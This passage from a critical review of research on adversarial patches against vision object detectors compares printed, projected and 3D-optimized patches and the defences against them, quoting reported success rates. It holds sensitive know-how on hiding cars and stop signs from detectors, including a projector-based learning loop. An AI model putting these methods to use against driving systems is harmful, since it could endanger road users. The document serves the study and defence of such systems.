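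For the physical test, the researchers put printed patches on two remote-controlled toy cars and drove them towards a camera. YOLOv5 labelled the cars as buses 95.9% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a random patch. The rate was 83% with the patch on the trunk and 94.2% with it on the door. But with the patch on the door, a third of the detections were double, so the detector reported only a bus in roughly 60 to 67% of cases.

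The comparison with a random patch makes this test better controlled than the screen experiment, and the gap is far too large for the surface of the paper alone to explain. But each video lasted three to four seconds, about 80 frames, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the test is equivalent to only a few drives. The toy-car setup also lacks the distances, weather and motion blur of a real junction. Shapira and colleagues link to a short video of the attack on a real car but give no success rate for it.

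### Defences against patches on objects

Elovici and Shabtai's group later worked on detecting false labels. In *X-Detect*, Hofman, Giloni and colleagues (2023) considered a shopping cart that identifies products by camera. A thief could put a patch on an expensive bottle of wine to make it register as milk. The journal *Machine Learning* published the paper in September 2024.

X-Detect relies on the idea that an attacker optimizes a patch for one model and one way of processing the image. It checks the detector's label in two ways. The first cuts the product out of its background and matches its visual details against stored pictures of each product. The second blurs, sharpens, darkens and otherwise alters the image, then reruns the original detector on each version. If the combined result differs from the original label, X-Detect raises an alert.

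Hofman and colleagues recorded 1,700 videos with 17 printed patches and an equal number without patches. Of the attacks that had fooled the detector, the matching check caught 98% when the attacker had full access to the model, but it also flagged 30% of the ordinary videos. Adding the two checks' scores together caught 92% with no false alarms.

The "0%" false alarm rate in the abstract holds only for the Faster R-CNN models. With three other detectors, the combined versions raised false alarms in 2% to 4% of ordinary videos and caught 75% to 85% of the attacks. If one product in 1,000 carried a patch, a 2% false alarm rate would mean about 20 false alarms for every patched product.

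The researchers also tried to optimize patches that would evade X-Detect, and failed until they weakened the version of it used in the optimization. Their conclusion that evasion is impossible is too strong, because another attack might succeed. X-Detect needs a detected object whose label it can check, so it isn't designed for attacks that hide a car from the detector.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), Zheng, Sun and colleagues compared 11 defences by other groups, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. In their main test, patches meant to hide people reduced the average AP for people to 30.74%. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.53%. NutNet uses a generative model to find regions that don't resemble ordinary images. PAD did almost as well, at 76.12%, but took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

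In tests with printed patches, the defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of face-on, where AP was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. Steep angles make a defence look better because they weaken the attack, so a fair test has to include the frontal view.

Attackers who know the defence can often get around it. Zheng and colleagues found that PAD held up fairly well against patches optimized to evade it, while other defences, such as SAC, were easy to bypass. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) covered people in a pattern optimized against several versions of Faster R-CNN at once. It hid them from the undefended detector in 96.09% of images and from each of nine defended versions in at least 64.84%. One of the nine, a detector trained on adversarial images, missed people in 5.47% of images when the pattern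 was optimized against the undefended model, but in 76.56% when it was optimized against that detector.

Patch size also matters. In a digital test by Zhang and colleagues, making a patch 1.5 times as wide and high cancelled the benefit of one defence. This is a concern for cars because they have room for much larger patterns than the cardboard squares used in many pedestrian tests.

Newer defences have improved on some of these results but have not fully stopped patch attacks. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) raised the AP of the recent detector RF-DETR from 72.74% to 89.24% under a patch attack. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternated between training YOLOv10 on patches and optimizing new patches against the retrained detector. Each round made the detector more robust, but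 the next patches still reduced its performance. Zheng and colleagues tested their defences on pedestrians and left patches on cars to future work.

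## 3D scene models and patches trained on the real object

Hoory and colleagues optimized their screen patterns on flat images, and the patterns were much less successful in the car park. Two other projects by the group tried to close this digital-to-physical gap. Mathov and colleagues made the simulation more realistic by using a 3D copy of the scene. Biton and colleagues skipped simulation and used a projector to optimize the patch on the real object.

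### Optimizing in a 3D copy of the scene

A photo shows a scene from one position and in one light. An attacker can paste a patch into the photo and then rotate, shrink or brighten it, but this ignores the shape of the object underneath. If a patch facing the camera wraps a third of the way round a mug, its edges turn 60 degrees away from the camera, so details there look half as wide as in the middle. A lamp on one side also makes one edge brighter than the other.

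Mathov and colleagues therefore used a 3D digital approximation of an existing scene. The attacker can add, move or change anything in it, and so can produce training images without taking new photographs. According to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues, 2023), Mathov's team rendered images of the replica and projected the patch onto one of its objects during training. They then printed the patch, put it on the real object and tested an object detector on video from a moving camera.

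Ordinary 3D rendering software doesn't provide the gradient that the optimizer needs. Răduţoiu and colleagues list Mathov's method as working without a differentiable renderer. This is possible because the camera's position and the object's shape determine which point of the pattern appears at each image pixel on the patch. The optimizer can therefore change the pattern's colours without differentiating the rest of the rendering.

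Mathov and colleagues made a patch for one everyday scene and designed an evaluation that others can repeat in the replica and in the real world. Matching the conditions helps explain failures. If a patch works from one camera position in the replica but fails from the same position in the real scene, the viewing angle alone can't be the reason. Mathov and colleagues report that their framework's patches are robust to different real-world settings. Because they used only one scene, their results can show that the approach can work, but not how often it does.

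The main drawback is that somebody has to model each scene. Shapira and colleagues needed only a few minutes of traffic camera video to optimize their hood patch, but *REVAMP* (2023) points out that creating a realistic 3D scene takes expertise in modelling and rendering. REVAMP, a tool for testing attacks in simulated scenes, lets users choose a ready-made scene or create their own. A ready-made scene saves work for a researcher who needs any realistic street, but an attacker who needs a copy of a particular junction still has to build it.

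### Patches for several cameras

Răduţoiu and colleagues extended the idea to a car with three front cameras. Their patch is meant to make YOLOv3 report the patch itself as a person, car, traffic light or stop sign in all three cameras at once, not to hide an object. At each training step, they put the patch on a 3D model of a barrel, sign or billboard, rendered the model from three side-by-side positions, and updated the patch using the detector's output for all three views. The renderer is differentiable, so the gradient passes through the whole process.

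They compared this method with ShapeShifter, an earlier attack that uses flat transformations such as rotation, resizing and shearing. They showed the patches on a monitor in front of three cameras and counted a trial as a success if the detector reported the intended object in at least one camera's view. The success rate was 71% with the 3D method and 51% with ShapeShifter.

They also gave each patch a score from 0 to 9 by multiplying the number of cameras fooled by the sum of the detection scores. ShapeShifter's patches averaged 2.08, patches rendered in 3D from one position averaged 2.51, and patches rendered from three positions averaged 2.99. Nearly all the improvement came from patches meant to be detected as traffic lights or stop signs. For "car" patches, ShapeShifter scored 3.55 and the full 3D method scored 3.56.

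ShapeShifter's patches did much worse when they faced away from the cameras. On a rotated billboard, which is flat and doesn't bend the patch, the share of its "person" patches that fooled all three cameras fell from 48% to 3%. This test favours the 3D method because the researchers rotated the billboard in a renderer and showed the images on the monitor, so the test images came from the same kind of simulation as the training images. On a T-shirt, which was not among the training objects, the 3D method did better than ShapeShifter for two of the four classes and worse for the other two. An attacker seems to need a 3D model of the specific object that will carry the patch.

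### How well simulations predict real results

*AdvScene* describes a more direct check of simulated scenes. The researchers photographed seven real scenes, each with one main object such as a stop sign or a laptop, and reconstructed them using Gaussian splatting. This technique represents a scene as a large number of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs fitted to the photos, so nobody has to model the scene by hand. The researchers added a patch to each reconstruction, attached a printed copy to the real object and compared the two from the same camera positions. They also tried the usual shortcut of warping a flat patch and pasting it into the image. These are the attack's success rates:

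| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photos | Pasted patch | Reconstructed scene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
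| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The researchers report a consistency of 99.30% for the reconstruction, which is 100% minus the overall difference of 0.7 points. This figure overstates the reconstruction's accuracy because overestimates in some conditions cancel out underestimates in others. Beyond three metres, the reconstruction overestimated the success rate by about 15 to 17 points and was less accurate than simple pasting. This is a serious weakness for road scenes, where a car has to detect signs from much farther away.

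In the real photos, the patch almost never worked at steep angles from under a metre, but from one to three metres it worked better at steep angles than face-on. The rates come from only seven scenes, so they may depend heavily on which objects the researchers photographed and from which positions. The physical comparison used an image classifier, and the results for detectors come only from rendered images.

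The rendered tests do help answer Wei and colleagues' question of how much each random transformation contributes to a patch's robustness. In targeted attacks on classifiers, patches optimized without any transformations had almost no effect away from the original viewpoint. Varying the patch's position, angle and size during optimization produced most of the improvement, while blur, noise and compression on their own produced almost none. The non-printability score made little difference, but this is weak evidence about its value for real patches because rendered patches are never printed.

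*AdvScene* leaves out changes in lighting, which seem to be harder to simulate than geometry. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) set up an indoor scene with objects such as a cup, a bottle and a tennis racket, and added a printed patch meant to suppress every detection. They then changed the scene physically and tried to reproduce each change digitally. Rotating the patch had similar effects in both versions, although the digital patch was stronger.

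Colour was much harder to match. Schack and colleagues lit the scene with a coloured lamp and trained a small neural network to find the digital brightness, contrast, hue and saturation that best reproduced the result. YOLOv3's mean AP (averaged over all classes) was 0.40 under the real lamp but 0.14 in the digital version, so the simulation made the patch look much more effective than it was. Bright light caused a similar error. The printed patch stopped working when the real image became overexposed, but the digital patch worked at every brightness they tried.

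One reason may be that different materials reflect coloured light differently, while the digital settings change the whole image in the same way. But the researchers trained the matching network on only 23 images, so a better simulation might have come closer.

### Learning a patch with a projector

Biton and colleagues avoid having to simulate colour and light at all. Their framework, PAPLA (Physical-domain Adversarial Patch Learning Augmentation), repeats three steps:

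1. Project the current patch onto the object.
2. Film the object and run the detector on the image.
3. Use an existing attack algorithm to update the patch so that the detector's confidence falls.

The filmed image includes the effects of the object's colour, the room's lighting and the camera, so nobody has to model them. No gradient is available for the light's path from the projector to the camera, but each new image shows the real effect of the last update, so errors don't build up unnoticed as they can in a simulation. This method would be far too slow with printed patches, because each update would require a new print.

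In the laboratory, the researchers used PAPLA with two existing attacks, DPatch and NAP (short for "naturalistic adversarial patch"). The camera had two lenses, and in one version of the test they took the higher of the two confidence scores, so the patch had to fool both lenses. These are YOLOv3's confidence scores with DPatch:

| Object | Printed, one lens | Projected, one lens | Projected, both lenses |
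| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Model car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The projected patches hid all four objects at a threshold of 0.5 with one lens, but the detector would still report the car and the cup with both lenses. Since the lenses are in slightly different positions, the effect probably depends heavily on viewpoint. NAP reduced Faster R-CNN's confidence in the car and the cup to 0 with one lens, but in a separate set of ten runs it lowered the confidence in the stop sign by only 15% on average.

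Outdoors, the researchers used NAP against YOLOv4. The detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0 for a parked car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for a stop sign. It would miss the sign at a threshold of 0.4 but report the sign at 0.25. The confidence figures come from the final iteration, and because confidence fluctuated during learning, stopping a little earlier or later might have given quite different results.

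### Conditions that limit the projector

Biton and colleagues tested the model car under 81 combinations of projector, room lighting, distance and angle. Distance mattered most. The median drop in confidence was 0.65% at half a metre, 15.91% at one metre and 76.53% at one and a half metres. Beyond that, the detector missed the car even without a patch, so the attack worked best near the limit of the detector's range.

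Angle and projector strength seemed to matter too, although neither effect was statistically significant. The median drop was 45.49% face-on, but only 10.51% and 6.34% from 20 degrees to either side, even though the researchers trained a new patch for each position. The median drop was 29.6% with the brightest projector, compared with 9.18% and 6.74% with the two weaker ones.

The surface has to be light-coloured as well as large enough. Projected patches reduced Faster R-CNN's detection confidence to zero for white, light grey and yellow cups, but by less than half for a blue one. A projector can only add light, and a blue surface reflects little of the red and yellow in a pattern.

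The researchers' conclusion that PAPLA is robust to different lighting is too strong. They base it on room light having no statistically significant effect, but the median drop shrank from 12.67% to 8.86% as the light increased from 100 to 400 lux, and 400 lux is ordinary office lighting. Direct sunlight can reach about 100,000 lux, and they give no light level for the outdoor test. Sunlight washed out Hoory and colleagues' screens, and it would probably wash out a projected pattern too.

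PAPLA also can't follow a moving object, and it doesn't work on a hollow one such as a bicycle. The researchers suggest parked cars and road signs as targets, with self-driving cars as the victims. But they trained and tested each patch from a fixed camera position, whereas a passing car's viewpoint keeps changing. A 3D scene can supply as many viewpoints as the attacker wants, but unlike PAPLA, it only approximates the colours.

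### Does digital optimization fail?

Biton and colleagues argue that an attacker must train the patch in the physical world to ensure that the attack succeeds. Their main evidence is the test on five objects and two detectors, in which digital patches lost most of their effect when printed.

The patches were already weak in digital form. At a threshold of 0.5, they would have hidden the object in only two of the ten object-detector pairs. The researchers used two standard attacks, DPatch and Robust DPatch, at a software library's default settings, and mention no added smoothness term or non-printability score. Schack and colleagues note that the original DPatch work tested the attack only digitally, so it is not surprising that these patches did badly in print.

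Other printed patches have done much better, including Shapira and colleagues' hood patch. Schack and colleagues also tested small printed patches that partly covered one object at a time, which lowered YOLOv5's confidence to 0 for a cup and a bottle, and from 0.92 to 0.13 for a tennis racket. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) describes stickers designed on a 3D model of a car that hid real cars from an infrared detector with a 91.49% success rate. Digitally optimized patches can therefore work in the physical world, though this isn't guaranteed. Biton and colleagues say they are not arguing against earlier work with printed patches.

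They also found that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed versions of a patch. This figure counts even a change in brightness from 200 to 201, and by the same measure, 78.26% of pixels differed between photos of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. The largest difference in any single pixel is more informative, averaging 221 between the digital and printed versions and 75 between the successive photos. Printing therefore seems to change the image much more than ordinary camera noise does, although a slightly misaligned sticker could also cause large differences at sharp edges.

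The comparison between printed and projected patches has a more basic problem because PAPLA changes two things at once. It moves the optimization into the real scene and replaces ink with light. Projected patches changed the image about four times as much as printed ones, measured by the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. The researchers suggest this is partly because the projector's light affects the patch's surroundings.

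Projected patches even did better than digital ones, which don't have to work under physical conditions. When the researchers used NAP on a potted plant, Faster R-CNN's confidence was 0.78 with the digital patch and 0.56 with the projected one. Closing the gap between digital and physical performance can't by itself explain that result. The researchers report no test with a random pattern or plain light from the same projector, and none in which they projected the digitally optimized patch. In the laboratory, confidence started high and fell during learning, so the projector's light can't be the whole explanation, but how much it contributes is unclear.

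Distance also complicates the comparison. In their first test, the researchers filmed the printed patches from half a metre, where PAPLA's projected patches barely affected the car. Later tests compared projected and printed patches at equal distances, and the projected ones were clearly more effective.

The advantage was smaller on other detectors. The researchers report that NAP patches learned with PAPLA on Faster R-CNN lowered the confidence of five detectors by 52.4% on average, compared with 39.1% for digital ones. For DPatch, learned on YOLOv3, the figures are 35.6% and 19.8%. But these averages include the detector used to learn each patch. Without it, the averages are about 49% and 41% for NAP, and 22% and 18% for DPatch. The researchers did not test a patch optimized in a 3D scene, so it is unknown whether PAPLA would also do better than the kind of simulation Mathov and colleagues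 used.
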